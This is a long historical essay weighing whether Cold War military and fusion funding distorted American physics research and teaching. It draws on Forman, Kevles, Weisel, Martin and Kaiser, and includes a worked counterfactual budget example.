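A laser beam strong enough to destroy a warhead would also change the air it passed through, so working out whether a laser weapon was possible meant studying how matter behaves in very intense light. Consultants for the Institute for Defense Analyses began to study such weapons in the early 1960s. They included Townes and Bloembergen, the inventor of the three-level maser. AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018), the abstract of a lecture by Wilson, credits these consultants with launching nonlinear optics, for which Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize.

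According to Wilson, as summarized in *Beyond the Crystal Maze* (Martin and Janssen, 2015), moving between campus and secret committees let these physicists turn a military question into one of basic conceptual importance and back again. By the late 1960s their research had ended hopes of intercepting missiles with lasers, but they had also found key features of the new field.

Consultants like Bloembergen had more freedom than a physicist carrying out a contract. They helped define the military's question, and they could bring the interesting part of it back to their students. Martin and Janssen therefore credit Wilson with restoring to scientists some of the agency that Forman's account had taken from them. This supports Kevles, but Forman's percentages would not reflect the military's influence on a professor who worked on such a problem with a civilian grant.

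The theorist Norman Kroll was another such adviser, like Bloembergen. AIP's *Interview of Norman Kroll* (1986) covers his study of magnetrons at the Columbia Radiation Laboratory and his work with Lamb on calculating a small shift in atomic energy levels, one of the first major tests of quantum electrodynamics. Kroll also worked in particle physics and took part in laser studies for JASON, the Pentagon's group of summer advisers. His work would have to be classified as fundamental or device physics project by project, and perhaps year by year.

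The later history of laser weapons suggests how closely tied the expertise and the defense money had become. After President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, the American Physical Society asked Bloembergen to lead a study of whether its beam weapons were feasible. The study was supposed to be completely independent, but most of its members worked or consulted for organizations that the program funded. Wilson has since written a more critical book about Cold War science advisers and arms control. He told the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that they "wore a progressive face" while protecting existing arrangements. That judgment concerns their politics, and their results in optics could still be as fundamental as they seemed.

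### Two meanings of "basic" in plasma physics

Some of the disagreement over physicists like these may be about what counts as basic physics. Weisel distinguishes two conceptions of it, which he calls "Big Questions" (the search for ultimate constituents and origins) and "Properties and Phenomena" (the study of how a class of systems behaves).

Plasma physics belongs to the second kind. Its theorists started from Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism and the Boltzmann equation, which describes how a large collection of particles moves, and did not expect to replace either. In 1969 Harold Grad of New York University wrote that plasmas vary more than "air, water, peanut butter, and superfluid helium" do. He thought his subject needed many different theories to cover them.

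Fusion research was going badly in the 1960s, and some physicists turned to simpler experiments. Nathan Rynn and Nicola D'Angelo at Princeton built the Q machine, in which beams of cesium or potassium struck hot tungsten plates and formed a quiet plasma in a straight magnetic field. These metals are useless as fusion fuel, but the machine let physicists study one effect at a time. In the late 1960s Francis Chen and his student David Mosher used a Q machine to suppress an instability by twisting the magnetic field. Their method later became important in fusion research, where experiments had been too complicated for physicists to discover it.

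In 1968, Soviet physicists reported excellent results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, and oil prices later rose. Federal funding for magnetic fusion grew from about $30 million in 1972 to $410 million in 1981. Robert Hirsch, who ran the AEC's program, told physicists, "Don't play around with idealized systems any longer than you absolutely have to."

Weisel measured part of the effect by counting papers at the annual meetings of the American Physical Society's plasma division. Tokamaks accounted for 24 of 520 papers in 1970 (5 percent) and 89 of 715 in 1973 (12 percent). Papers on plasmas made with lasers rose to 16 percent in 1973, but the government had declassified laser fusion the year before, so some of the increase was existing work becoming public. Sessions on astrophysical and space plasmas accounted for about 4 percent of papers in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

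Individual careers changed too. Bruno Coppi of MIT published nearly two papers a year on astrophysics between 1964 and 1973, almost a fifth of his output. Between 1974 and 1980, when he was working intensely on fusion, he averaged less than one. He had tried to keep both subjects by designing a tokamak with a magnetic field strong enough for astrophysical studies. Harry Robertson of the University of Miami recalled that the AEC cut off almost all its money for plasma research at universities, and he left the field.

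But fusion and military money also paid for basic discoveries. Barrett Ripin moved from a university to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1973 because it had lasers that universities lacked. In the 1980s the Defense Nuclear Agency paid his group to imitate high-altitude nuclear explosions in the laboratory. The group found that the rules for scaling a one-centimeter experiment up to a 1,000-kilometer explosion also worked for supernovae. Ripin concluded that the applied program had helped his basic research by giving him access to plasmas he could not otherwise have made.

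Weisel therefore agrees with Geiger in part. Work directed at fusion power often did define the frontier of basic plasma physics, and many of the people doing it rightly thought of it as basic. But the concentration on fusion also held back attempts to connect the branches of the subject. Geiger had praised a university research system with many sources of support, and Weisel answers that plasma physics had one enormous patron, which cared mainly about fusion.

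A National Research Council panel reported in 1986 that direct support for basic laboratory plasma research had "practically vanished", and in 1995 another committee called basic experiments the area of fastest decline. Both groups were made up of physicists asking for more money, so they had a reason to describe the decline starkly, but Coppi's publications and Robertson's departure suggest that it was real.

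### The low rank of solid-state physics

A physicist who counts only the Big Questions as basic will find far more distortion than one who accepts both kinds. In 1972 a National Research Council committee rated each branch of physics for intrinsic merit, meaning its contribution to understanding the world, and extrinsic merit, meaning its technological usefulness. Particle physics, astrophysics and relativity scored high on intrinsic merit and low on extrinsic merit. Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, scored about equally on both. The committee judged plasma physics, acoustics and optics valuable mainly for their uses, although work in optics had included Scully and Lamb's explanation of how laser light changes at threshold.

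Solid-state physics matters most here because so many physicists worked in it. The American Physical Society formed a division for it in 1947, which has been the society's largest since the early 1960s. Particle physicists made up only about 10 percent of the profession in 1993. Yet the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli called the study of solids "Schmutzphysik", or dirt physics, and the particle theorist Murray Gell-Mann reportedly called it "squalid state physics". Solid-state physicists themselves did much to keep the jokes in circulation, to rally against the people who looked down on them.

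In *Solid State Insurrection* (2018), the historian Joseph Martin traces this low rank to the field's origins. The founders of the American Physical Society in 1899 wanted a refuge for pure science, and the society served industrial physicists poorly. In the 1940s, six physicists led by Roman Smoluchowski of General Electric campaigned for a division that would welcome industrial physicists, though some colleagues worried that it would compromise the society's purpose. Solid-state physics then grew faster than the rest of physics and brought in many people whose work the ideal of pure science had kept at the margins.

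Suppose a department has twenty physicists, of whom two study particles, twelve study how solids behave, and six build devices. The share doing fundamental work is 10 percent if only particle physics counts as fundamental, and 70 percent if the study of solids counts too. A historian who finds that military money enlarged the group studying solids could call this a retreat from fundamental physics or an advance of it, depending on the definition.

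In a 1972 article, "More Is Different", the theorist Philip Anderson argued that fundamental knowledge exists at every level of complexity, which is a reason to choose the higher figure. Knowing the laws that govern electrons, for example, is not enough to predict what a very large number of them will do together in a metal. Martin also found solid-state physicists who called research fundamental because researchers in neighboring subjects could use it. By that test, a military project like Ripin's could produce fundamental physics, while a very precise measurement that nobody else needed might not. These arguments were useful to solid-state physicists seeking grants, just as particle physicists had benefited from their own definition. That does not make the arguments false, but it means neither definition gives a historian a neutral standard.

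Martin and Janssen think historians have copied the physicists' ranking, a mistake they call the "fundamentalist fallacy". They searched a database of writing on the history of science and found 882 items on nuclear, particle or high-energy physics and 65 on solid-state, condensed-matter, molecular or chemical physics. They also describe work on the early decades of quantum mechanics by Jeremiah James and Christian Joas, who argue that supposed applications of the theory helped to settle its foundations. Ideas such as tunneling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, developed partly through attempts to explain molecules and other systems beyond the atomic spectra that dominate the usual story. If James and Joas are right, the exchange that Bromberg found in Scully's career is older than Cold War funding.

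The ranking may also have hidden how much particle physics depended on condensed matter physics. Martin argues that policymakers often did not distinguish between branches of physics. They saw one subject that produced both deep knowledge and useful technology, and transistors and new materials reinforced their belief that physics as a whole was worth funding. According to Martin (2018), in *Prestige Asymmetry in American Physics*, reporters emphasized intellectual achievement in high-energy physics and technology in condensed matter physics. On this account, the particle physics that Kevles cites could prosper without military uses partly because other physicists produced useful technology.

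Forman could still defend a narrower thesis, that within solid-state physics, military money favored materials that might make better electronics over others that were equally interesting. This doesn't require solids to be less fundamental than particles. It also doesn't depend on which definition of "basic" one uses, because physicists studying either kind of material would be studying the properties of matter.

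### How a whole field divided its time

The careers of Scully, Bloembergen and Kroll show that one person could do both fundamental and applied physics well. These examples cannot establish what proportion of physicists did both, or whether the balance between the two kinds of work changed. Physics could have moved in the direction Forman described even if many physicists did both.

These three were also unusual. Secret committees recruited physicists who were already distinguished, and distinguished physicists could set aside a sponsor's problem when a better one came along. They also left papers and gave interviews. A physicist at a small university who depended on one contract is less likely to have done either, and Robertson's case suggests that a physicist in that position had less choice of problems.

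To settle the matter for a whole field, a count would have to include ordinary physicists and their students' theses. It would also need a definition of fundamental work fixed in advance, and a second tally using the rival definition. Weisel's conference figures come closest, but they cover only a few years of one society's meetings. They also leave out physicists who moved to other groups, even if their research stayed the same. By 1995 Ripin was worried that researchers on low-temperature plasmas were leaving the division for groups such as the American Vacuum Society.

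## Enrollment growth and the calculational style of teaching

Few ordinary physicists leave papers or give interviews, but after the war nearly all of them took the same graduate courses. Kaiser uses those courses to argue that the Cold War changed physics through teaching as well as through research contracts. The federal government wanted large numbers of physicists, and universities expanded to train them. Professors with crowded lecture halls then stopped discussing what quantum mechanics means and taught students to calculate with it, though no program officer had asked them to.

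### Physicists as a stockpile

American universities' annual output of physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, Kaiser found in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). At the growth rate of the 1930s, doubling would have taken eighteen years. Some of this growth made up for the war, which had emptied the graduate schools, and the GI Bill paid for veterans to study in every field. But physics grew nearly twice as fast as chemistry. By the mid-1950s, universities were awarding as many physics PhDs in two years as the country had between 1861 and 1929.

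Officials and the leaders of the profession wanted still more. In 1948 Henry Barton, director of the American Institute of Physics, compared trained people to rubber and tin, which the country would spend a million dollars to survey and conserve in an emergency. After the Korean War began, Physics Today's *Scientific Manpower* (1950) reported that the draft was gathering speed and that nobody had an effective way to stop it from wasting scientists' training. That December, twelve days after the president declared a national emergency, Smyth, the AEC commissioner who wanted to stockpile scientists, said that the country had to plan for the next two decades. In the early 1950s the NSF set up a national register of scientists so that the government could mobilize them in wartime.

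Most of the new physicists were white men. Women earned about 16 percent of physics bachelor's degrees in the 1930s, but Kaiser found that they earned only 4 percent in the 1950s. Their share of doctorates fell from 4 percent to 2 percent.

### Counting Soviet graduates

Two Russian émigrés in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supplied the numbers for the next campaign. Nicholas DeWitt worked at Harvard's Russian Research Center and Alexander Korol at MIT's Center for International Studies, both of which the CIA secretly funded. The National Science Foundation published the first report, DeWitt's *Soviet Professional Manpower*, in 1955. Korol's report followed in 1957, and DeWitt's second in 1961.

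Korol and DeWitt both warned against simply comparing Soviet and American degree totals. Many Soviet students earned their degrees by correspondence, mailing homework to overworked instructors and never entering a laboratory. Others specialized narrowly; a metallurgy student might major in one of eleven branches of nonferrous metals. Korol refused to print Soviet and American enrollments side by side, for fear of "unwarranted implications". DeWitt printed such tables but added a long appendix on their pitfalls.

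American officials and journalists took from DeWitt's tables the claim that the Soviet Union was training "two to three times" as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The ratio can be reconstructed from the figures Kaiser gives. When DeWitt included extension and correspondence students, he found about four American degrees for every three Soviet ones. Roughly a quarter of the American degrees were in science and technology, against three quarters of the Soviet ones, which gives 4 × ¼ = 1 American technical degree for every 3 × ¾ = 2¼ Soviet ones. Among full-time students, however, the United States awarded three degrees for every Soviet one. If the same shares held for them, the two countries awarded equal numbers of technical degrees to full-time students (3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾), and the Soviet lead came entirely from the extension and correspondence students DeWitt and Korol had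 warned about.

The count also covered the wrong subjects. Citing DeWitt's findings, Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union was turning out twice as many engineers as the United States, 80 percent more agricultural specialists and three times as many physicians. DeWitt's "engineering and applied sciences" category included agriculture and medicine but left out mathematics and the natural sciences. Replacing agriculture and medicine with mathematics and the natural sciences cut the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. In physics alone, the United States awarded about twice as many degrees as the Soviet Union.

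Concern about engineers would have had some basis. According to the CIA's *Scientific Manpower Resources of the USSR*, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about 1.2 million scientific and technical workers, and the Soviet Union was graduating many more each year. But according to the same document, the United States had 265,000 people in research and teaching, while the Soviet Union had 175,000. A mid-1950s document printed for the U.S. Congress lamented the "gloomy statistics" and blamed American policies of "laissez-faire".

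Kaiser blames officials and journalists for dropping the caveats, but DeWitt was less cautious in public than in his appendix. In *Research Associate Makes Report on Soviet* (1960), an account of his second report in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, he put Soviet training of engineers "way above" the American. After the book came out, the Crimson's *DeWitt Discusses Russian Lead in Science* attributed to him the "two to three times" claim, which rested on 190,000 Soviet graduates a year against 90,000 American ones.

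### Sputnik and the fellowships

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, two weeks before Korol's report appeared. According to Physics Today's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, Isidor Rabi, Townes's former department head at Columbia, was then chairman of the Science Advisory Committee. He urged President Eisenhower to use the satellite as a reason to train more scientists. Elmer Hutchisson, the new director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence the public. Hans Bethe of Cornell repeated the two-to-three ratio in radio talks, although his penciled notes on the typescript show that he didn't know where it came from.

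This episode supports Kevles's account, since physicists were using a military scare to get money for their own field. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education in subjects it considered important to defense. In four years the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year. American universities had been producing about 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, so Kaiser calls the act a 70 percent increase in the country's capacity to fund such students. The real increase was probably smaller, because the act also covered foreign area studies.

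### A bubble in doctorates

Drawing on the economist Robert Shiller, Kaiser compares the growth of physics to a speculative bubble. Shiller defines a bubble as a period when prices stay high through "investors' enthusiasm rather than by consistent estimation of real value", and he says it grows through hype, amplification and feedback. An exciting story draws attention to a stock or a house, the press repeats it, and the rising price leads more people to buy. In Kaiser's version, the hype was the Soviet ratio. Physicists and journalists amplified it after Sputnik, and the feedback came when Congress responded to the alarm by funding fellowships, which drew in more students.

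The number of doctorates behaved much like a price in a bubble. Physics PhDs grew about twice as fast as PhDs in all fields together. The number of universities awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. The annual total peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47 percent by 1980, compared with a fall of 8 percent across all fields. The job market turned even faster after the mid-1960s, as the American Institute of Physics' placement service recorded:

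| Year | Students looking for jobs | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

The fall came as the government cut defense and education spending and ended draft deferments for students.

The comparison with a bubble fits the second half of the boom better than the first. Doctorates were already doubling every 1.7 years before DeWitt published anything, so the Soviet ratio cannot explain that rise. Students who chose physics in the 1950s also chose reasonably, because there were more jobs than applicants into the mid-1960s. But the demand for physicists proved unsustainable, and much of it depended on government policy.

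Kaiser has good evidence that politics, rather than population, drove the boom. Americans aged 25 to 29 were a shrinking share of the population when doctorates were rising most steeply. Britain and Canada had similar universities and had helped to build the atomic bomb, but in the decade after Sputnik, British physics doctorates grew only as fast as doctorates in other fields, and Canadian ones grew more slowly. The Soviet Union matched the American pattern most closely.

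### Lecture notes and examinations

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, ψ. Physicists can use ψ to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement, but not to predict which result will occur. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this implies for cause and effect, and about what, if anything, a particle is doing when nobody measures it.

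*Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) describes how American students who took quantum mechanics in the 1930s heard a lot about arguments over its conceptual foundations. Robert Oppenheimer taught the subject at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time. Nearly 20 percent of his 1939 lecture notes dealt with conceptual questions, including clever attempts to get around the uncertainty principle and why they fail. From 1929 to 1969, doctoral students at Caltech recorded their examiners' questions in shared notebooks. In the 1930s the examiners asked about the physical meaning of ψ and how observation differs in quantum and classical mechanics.

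By 1953 a Caltech student was complaining that the work he had put into "paradoxes and queer logical points was of no use in the exam". Other students advised those who came after them to memorize the standard calculations. By the mid-1950s, standard calculations had replaced essay questions about interpretation on written exams at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia, Pennsylvania and MIT.

To find out why, Kaiser compared courses from the same period that had different class sizes. He collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses in quantum mechanics, and cites nine sets from 1950 to 1961. He estimated each course's enrollment from the number of PhDs the department awarded four and five years later. For four of the courses he also found actual enrollments, which agreed with his estimates.

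The courses fell into two groups. Classes in the first averaged 12.7 students and devoted 12.8 percent of their material to interpreting the theory, or about five lectures in a course of forty. Classes in the second averaged 39.3 students and devoted 2.6 percent, or about one lecture.

Lothar Nordheim taught one of the small classes, with a dozen students, at Duke in 1950. In his first lecture he asked them how probabilities affected causality. He spent two more lectures on the double-slit experiment, in which particles sent one at a time through two openings build up the pattern of a wave. At Cornell, Freeman Dyson had nearly three times as many students. He told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy". Nordheim had stopped at tunneling to ask whether one could speak of causality at all, but Dyson went straight on to apply the calculation to nuclei.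 In Chicago, Enrico Fermi spent twice as long on the mathematical functions that describe the electron in a hydrogen atom as on the uncertainty principle.

The difference between the groups is large, but the sample is only nine courses, and the groups differed in more than class size. The small classes included those at Duke, Nebraska and Minnesota, while the courses at Cornell, Chicago and Caltech emphasized calculation. Those three departments also had large research programs and probably more defense money. Class size may therefore be partly a proxy for other features of a department, including the kind of student it attracted.

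### Two kinds of homework

Two of Oppenheimer's former associates wrote the quantum mechanics textbooks that divided the postwar market. Leonard Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) introduced the Schrödinger equation on page 21, while David Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) reached it on page 191, after several chapters on the conceptual puzzles. Reviewers praised both. Schiff's book went through two more editions, but Bohm's publisher never reissued his during his lifetime. A Berkeley professor who had learned the subject from Schiff's book recalled that it had kept him too busy for "pseudo-philosophical speculations".

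Kaiser attributes the difference to rising student numbers, since Schiff's problems were ideal for large classes. But Bohm had refused to name names to the House Un-American Activities Committee, which was investigating supposed Communists in the atomic bomb project. Princeton forced him out months after his book appeared, and he left the country, while Schiff became head of Stanford's department and editor of his publisher's textbook series. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of crowding from that of the Red Scare, which was another way the Cold War could affect teaching.

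Kaiser and his assistants collected all 6,261 homework problems from 33 American quantum mechanics textbooks for first-year graduate students, published between 1949 and 1979. They sorted the problems into those that required a calculation and those that required an answer in words. While enrollments were growing, only about 10 percent of the problems required an answer in words. In books published just after enrollments fell, the share was nearly half.

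Many of the calculating problems asked students to change variables in the Schrödinger equation or evaluate integrals. For a particle of mass m on a spring, oscillating at angular frequency ω, the equation is

−(ħ²/2m) d²ψ/dx² + ½mω²x²ψ = Eψ,

where E is the energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Substituting ξ = x√(mω/ħ) turns this into

d²ψ/dξ² + (2E/ħω − ξ²)ψ = 0,

which is easier to solve. A grader can check the answer at a glance, and a student can get it right without any opinion about what ψ is.

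In their 1974 textbook, Robert Eisberg and Robert Resnick asked a very different kind of question about tunneling. They presented the argument that, because nobody can detect a particle while it is tunneling through a barrier, it makes no sense to claim that the process happens, and they asked students to find the fallacy. A good answer would explain that particles do turn up on the far side and would consider what quantum mechanics lets anyone claim about a particle between two measurements. At five minutes per answer, this one question would take a grader more than eight hours for a class of a hundred, the size of the largest courses at Berkeley and MIT in the mid-1950s.

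The count includes questions that require an answer in words but are not about interpretation. For example, Eisberg and Resnick also asked whether a blackbody always looks black, which tests whether the student understands a definition. The figures therefore probably overstate how much philosophy returned in the 1970s.

Kaiser does not think that teaching got worse. The later editions of Schiff's book included problems for beginning graduate students that would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. But working on these problems left students less time to study what the equations meant.

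### Crowding, war work or money

Schweber and Galison have suggested instead that wartime projects taught physicists to get numbers out quickly and lose patience with philosophy. Nordheim is a strong counterexample. He had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge uranium laboratory, and within months of teaching his course he was working full-time on the hydrogen bomb. Kaiser also considered whether departments were preparing students for industry, but found no correlation between how a department taught quantum mechanics and where its students got jobs.

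Physicists might also have thought that Niels Bohr had settled how to interpret quantum mechanics, but enrollments seem to explain the differences between countries' textbooks better. According to Physics World's *Paradigm shifts*, Bohr's supporters gave rival interpretations little consideration, and Wolfgang Pauli called Bohm's 1952 alternative "not even new nonsense". Bohr's influence was at least as strong in Europe, yet textbooks in France, West Germany and Austria, which had no great postwar surge in physics students, kept their long chapters on interpretation. Britain and the Soviet Union did have such a surge, and their textbooks contained few discussion problems until enrollments fell.

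Teachers' writing from the time also points to crowding. Edward Gerjuoy, another of Oppenheimer's former students, wrote in a 1956 review of Schiff's book that on questions like causality "the baffled student hardly knows what to write down". He added that instructors usually refused to examine students on them. At Stanford, ten to twelve new graduate students arrived each year in the early 1950s, and the faculty wrote notes on how each had done in oral examinations. As the number rose, reaching 37 in 1969, the faculty stopped writing the notes, replaced essays with calculations on the written examination, and considered true-false questions. In 1972 only sixteen students entered. That September, 40 percent of the examination problems called for short answers or essays, nearly double the previous share.

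Crowding also affected research. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist who worked on abstruse points in quantum field theory. The department chairman said that the theorist was a good enough researcher and teacher, but that his subject yielded too few topics suitable for doctoral students. Berkeley had over two hundred doctoral students in physics and needed professors who could give them manageable problems. If other departments reasoned the same way, high enrollment pushed research toward problems that a student could finish in a few years.

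Enrollment growth also pushed physicists into specialties. In 1928 Berkeley expected doctoral students to have a good general knowledge of all of physics, but few departments still required this after the war. The *Physical Review* grew from under 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974, and its editor suggested that subscribers tear out the articles they wanted and throw away the rest.

Kaiser's mechanism differs from the one Forman describes, in which sponsors favored work that was useful to them, because it did not require a patron to prefer one topic to another. The Berkeley theorist lost his job because his topic was hard to divide into theses, and field theory had no less military value than much of the particle physics that the AEC supported. If a foundation had paid for as many students, classes would probably have been as large and the homework the same.

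The effects of enrollment growth and military funding are hard to separate completely, because military research contracts had paid for the education of nearly all physics graduate students since the war. Enrollments and defense money rose and fell together, so the return of essay questions in the 1970s fits either explanation. The foreign comparison has the same problem, since Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear weapons in these years while West Germany and Austria were not. The best evidence that crowding itself mattered comes from differences among American classrooms in the 1950s, when a bomb physicist with twelve students could still discuss causality.

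If crowding had been the only cause, the older style should have returned when enrollments fell. It did in part, but much later Physics Today's *Teaching physics mysteries versus pseudoscience* still included a letter complaining that teachers of quantum mechanics "tacitly deny the mysteries". Students who learned the calculational style in 1955 were teaching by 1975, and may have taught as their own professors had.

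### The pragmatic style before 1945

American physicists may also have preferred calculation long before enrollments grew, in which case crowded classrooms strengthened an existing habit. Work by Schweber, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the historian Alexi Assmus on how Americans took up quantum theory between the wars supports a picture of practical theorists who worked closely with experimenters and worried less than Europeans about what the theory meant. Percy Bridgman of Harvard turned this attitude into a philosophy, operationalism, which held that a scientific concept means no more than the operations used to measure it.

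Kaiser found much more philosophy in prewar teaching than these historians had. The first American textbooks on quantum mechanics warned students of "philosophical difficulties" in their opening pages. Some interrupted the calculation of hydrogen's energy levels to discuss whether two mathematical solutions could both be physically meaningful if no experiment could distinguish them. Reviewers in the 1930s disputed particular interpretations but agreed that textbooks should address philosophical questions. By the 1950s and 1960s, reviewers praised textbooks for leaving them out.

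Both sides may be right, because asking whether an experiment could tell two solutions apart is a very pragmatic way of doing philosophy. Before the war, Americans may have favored practical answers to questions of interpretation, and afterward they may have largely stopped asking those questions in class.

Kaiser's comparison with the 1930s has a more serious limit. Many American physicists in that decade earned their doctorates without taking a course in quantum mechanics, so Oppenheimer's students were a minority. The typical student may have heard one lecture on the meaning of the theory in 1955 and none in 1935. Some of the apparent decline in philosophical discussion could therefore have come from quantum mechanics changing from a specialists' subject into part of every physicist's training. This objection does not affect his comparison of large and small classes, all of which met in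 1950 or later.

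## What physics is being compared with

The claim that military money distorted physics implies that physics would otherwise have been different. Testing it requires a baseline, a course that physics might plausibly have taken and that a historian can describe well enough to compare with what happened. The baseline need not be the proper course for physics, which Kevles objected does not exist. The candidates are American physics before the war, the same budget from a civilian agency, no large budget at all, physics abroad, and fields with other patrons. Whether the same facts look like damage or progress can depend on which baseline is used.

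### American physics before the war

The easiest comparison is with the physics of the 1930s, which existed and left records, but physics would have changed after 1939 under any patron. Kemble had reasons for his 1944 Harvard plan beyond the diminishing returns of spectroscopy. In the memorandum that Galison quotes, he complained that his colleague Percy Bridgman's high-pressure experiments had fallen short of their potential because Bridgman had no steady help from theorists. More of the gifted students were also choosing theory. These reasons came from inside physics and would have altered Harvard's research even without a Navy contract.

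A historian can allow for this by extending the prewar trends instead of assuming that physics would have stayed as it was in 1939, but then has to decide which trends to extend. Some of physics was already moving toward large projects. Philanthropists had paid millions of dollars for telescopes, Lawrence's cyclotrons took several people to run, and physicists at Stanford and Berkeley had begun joint projects with electrical engineers. Galison still thinks the war made the difference. He argues that no large collaboration between physicists and engineers had achieved enough before the war to make such work seem inevitable. Important parts of the profession came to accept it as an ideal between 1943 and 1948. A historian who starts from Lawrence's laboratory will conclude that big physics arrived somewhat earlier than it otherwise would have, while one who starts from an ordinary department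 may conclude that it would hardly have arrived at all.

Such a forecast could be badly wrong, as when surplus radar equipment revived spectroscopy within a few years of Kemble's plan. If Harvard's 1944 plan is the baseline, military technology drew physicists back to molecules they had been about to leave. That differs from what they had planned, but it is not a turn away from the traditional questions of physics.

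### The same money from a civilian agency

Another baseline is a world in which Congress created Bush's foundation in 1945 and gave it all the money that the defense agencies later spent on university physics. Physics would have grown as much as it did, but under a patron with different purposes, so this is the fairest test of Forman's claim that military purposes redirected physics. The crowding that Kaiser blamed for the change in teaching would also have happened, so this baseline would not count it as an effect of military funding.

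One possible baseline is a physics funded on the same scale by a civilian foundation, without the Cold War. But Congress probably would not have voted that much money without fear of the Soviet Union, since it kept the National Science Foundation's budget modest until Sputnik.

Civilian agencies would also have served Cold War purposes. The historian Audra Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, argues that the United States put atomic energy and space exploration under civilian agencies partly to show other countries that American science was open. An agency with that aim might have preferred research that impressed foreigners to research that helped the Navy, which would have given physicists different cues about what to propose.

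### No large budget at all

The federal government might also have stopped paying for university physics in 1945 and left it to the foundations, companies and universities that had supported it before. Against this baseline, defense agencies made most of postwar physics possible, and it is odd to say that they distorted research that would not otherwise have existed. But physics would then have been a small profession. Many of the physicists of 1955 would have had other jobs, so the question of which physics problems they would have chosen has no answer.

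American oceanography before the Second World War suggests what a science without a rich patron could look like. According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* in Issues in Science and Technology, it was an obscure, underfunded field whose researchers mostly did small-scale work in shallow coastal waters, while Norwegians, Britons and Germans led the subject. Navy funding could have left American oceanographers far better off than before even if it had neglected half of the interesting questions about the ocean.

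### An illustrative budget

A small calculation shows how much the choice between these baselines matters. The numbers are illustrative, except for the growth and the defense share, which come from Forman.

This example sets the prewar physics budget at 100 and assumes, for simplicity, that all of it paid for work physicists had chosen themselves. After 25-fold growth the budget is 2,500, of which defense agencies supply 98 percent, or 2,450, and everyone else supplies 50. If a fifth of the defense money, 490, pays for work physicists would have chosen anyway, and the other 50 does too, such work receives 540. That is over five times the prewar level, but only 22 percent of the budget.

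A historian will say that the military enriched physics if they measure levels of funding, and that it distorted physics if they measure shares. Under the same budget, physicists had more than five times as much money for their own problems, but 78 percent of the money went to work that they would not otherwise have done.

The result depends on the one-fifth, which nobody has measured. If f is the fraction of defense money that paid for work physicists would have chosen anyway, the total for such work is

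C = 50 + 2,450f.

| Fraction f | Work physicists would have chosen, C | Compared with prewar level | Share of whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | half | 2% |
| 2% | 99 | about the same | 4% |
| 10% | 295 | 3 times | 12% |
| 20% | 540 | 5 times | 22% |
| 50% | 1,275 | 13 times | 51% |
| 80% | 2,010 | 20 times | 80% |

The level passes its prewar value once f exceeds about 2 percent, but the share reaches one half only when f is about 49 percent. Between those values, physicists had more money for their own problems than before the war, while most of the budget went to something else. Geiger's view that the interests of patrons and scientists largely coincided would put f near the bottom of the table. Forman's view requires f to be well below a half.

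Each measure also implies a baseline. Comparing 540 with 100 assumes that without the military there would have been no large budget. If 540 is compared with 2,500 instead, the assumption is that another patron would have given physicists the same money and let them use it as they liked, which few patrons do. If a civilian agency had steered half of its spending, physicists would have had 1,250 for their own choices, and the loss from having a military patron would be 710 instead of 1,960.

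The starting point also matters, because Lawrence's medical donors had purposes of their own. Suppose only 70 percent of the nonmilitary money was free of a patron's influence, both before and after the war. With f still at a fifth, the total free money is 525, seven and a half times the old 70. Its share of all funding falls from 70 percent to 21 percent, a smaller drop than the one from 100 to 22.

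Counting people instead of dollars could change the answer again. If the work that physicists would not have chosen took four times as much money per person because it needed expensive equipment, the 1,960 spent on it would employ only as many people as 490 spent elsewhere. Slightly more than half of all physicists would then be working on problems of their own choosing, with 22 percent of the money. If the expensive machines were mostly accelerators that physicists wanted, the share of physicists working on such problems would instead be below 22 percent.

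Even a complete set of records might not yield a single value of f, because "anyway" is ambiguous. Townes himself chose to build the maser, but wartime radar had helped form his interests. Whether his grant belongs in the 490 depends on whether the baseline starts before or after the war.

### Gravitation and its private patrons

Gravitation offers a comparison within American physics because defense agencies ignored it until the mid-1950s. Few people then worked on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Peter Bergmann, a former assistant of Einstein's, said you could keep up with the field by knowing what your six best friends were doing.

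Rickles (2011), in *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context*, quotes letters that prominent physicists wrote in 1955 and 1956 to support a new institute for research on gravitation. Oppenheimer agreed that physicists had rather neglected the subject. John Toll, the head of physics at the University of Maryland, gave two reasons for the neglect. The first was that the problems were hard enough to challenge the best theorists and might take many years. The second was that federal agencies, which financed much of American physics through short-term contracts, mostly supported fields that seemed to have more immediate uses in defense.

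Toll's letter is strong evidence for Forman because it shows a department head at the time blaming defense contracts for the neglect of a fundamental subject. But Toll was writing to help raise money, and the first reason he gave was the difficulty of the work. Physicists themselves also caused some of the neglect. Samuel Goudsmit had recently proposed barring papers on general relativity from the *Physical Review*, and the Princeton physicist John Wheeler had to intervene.

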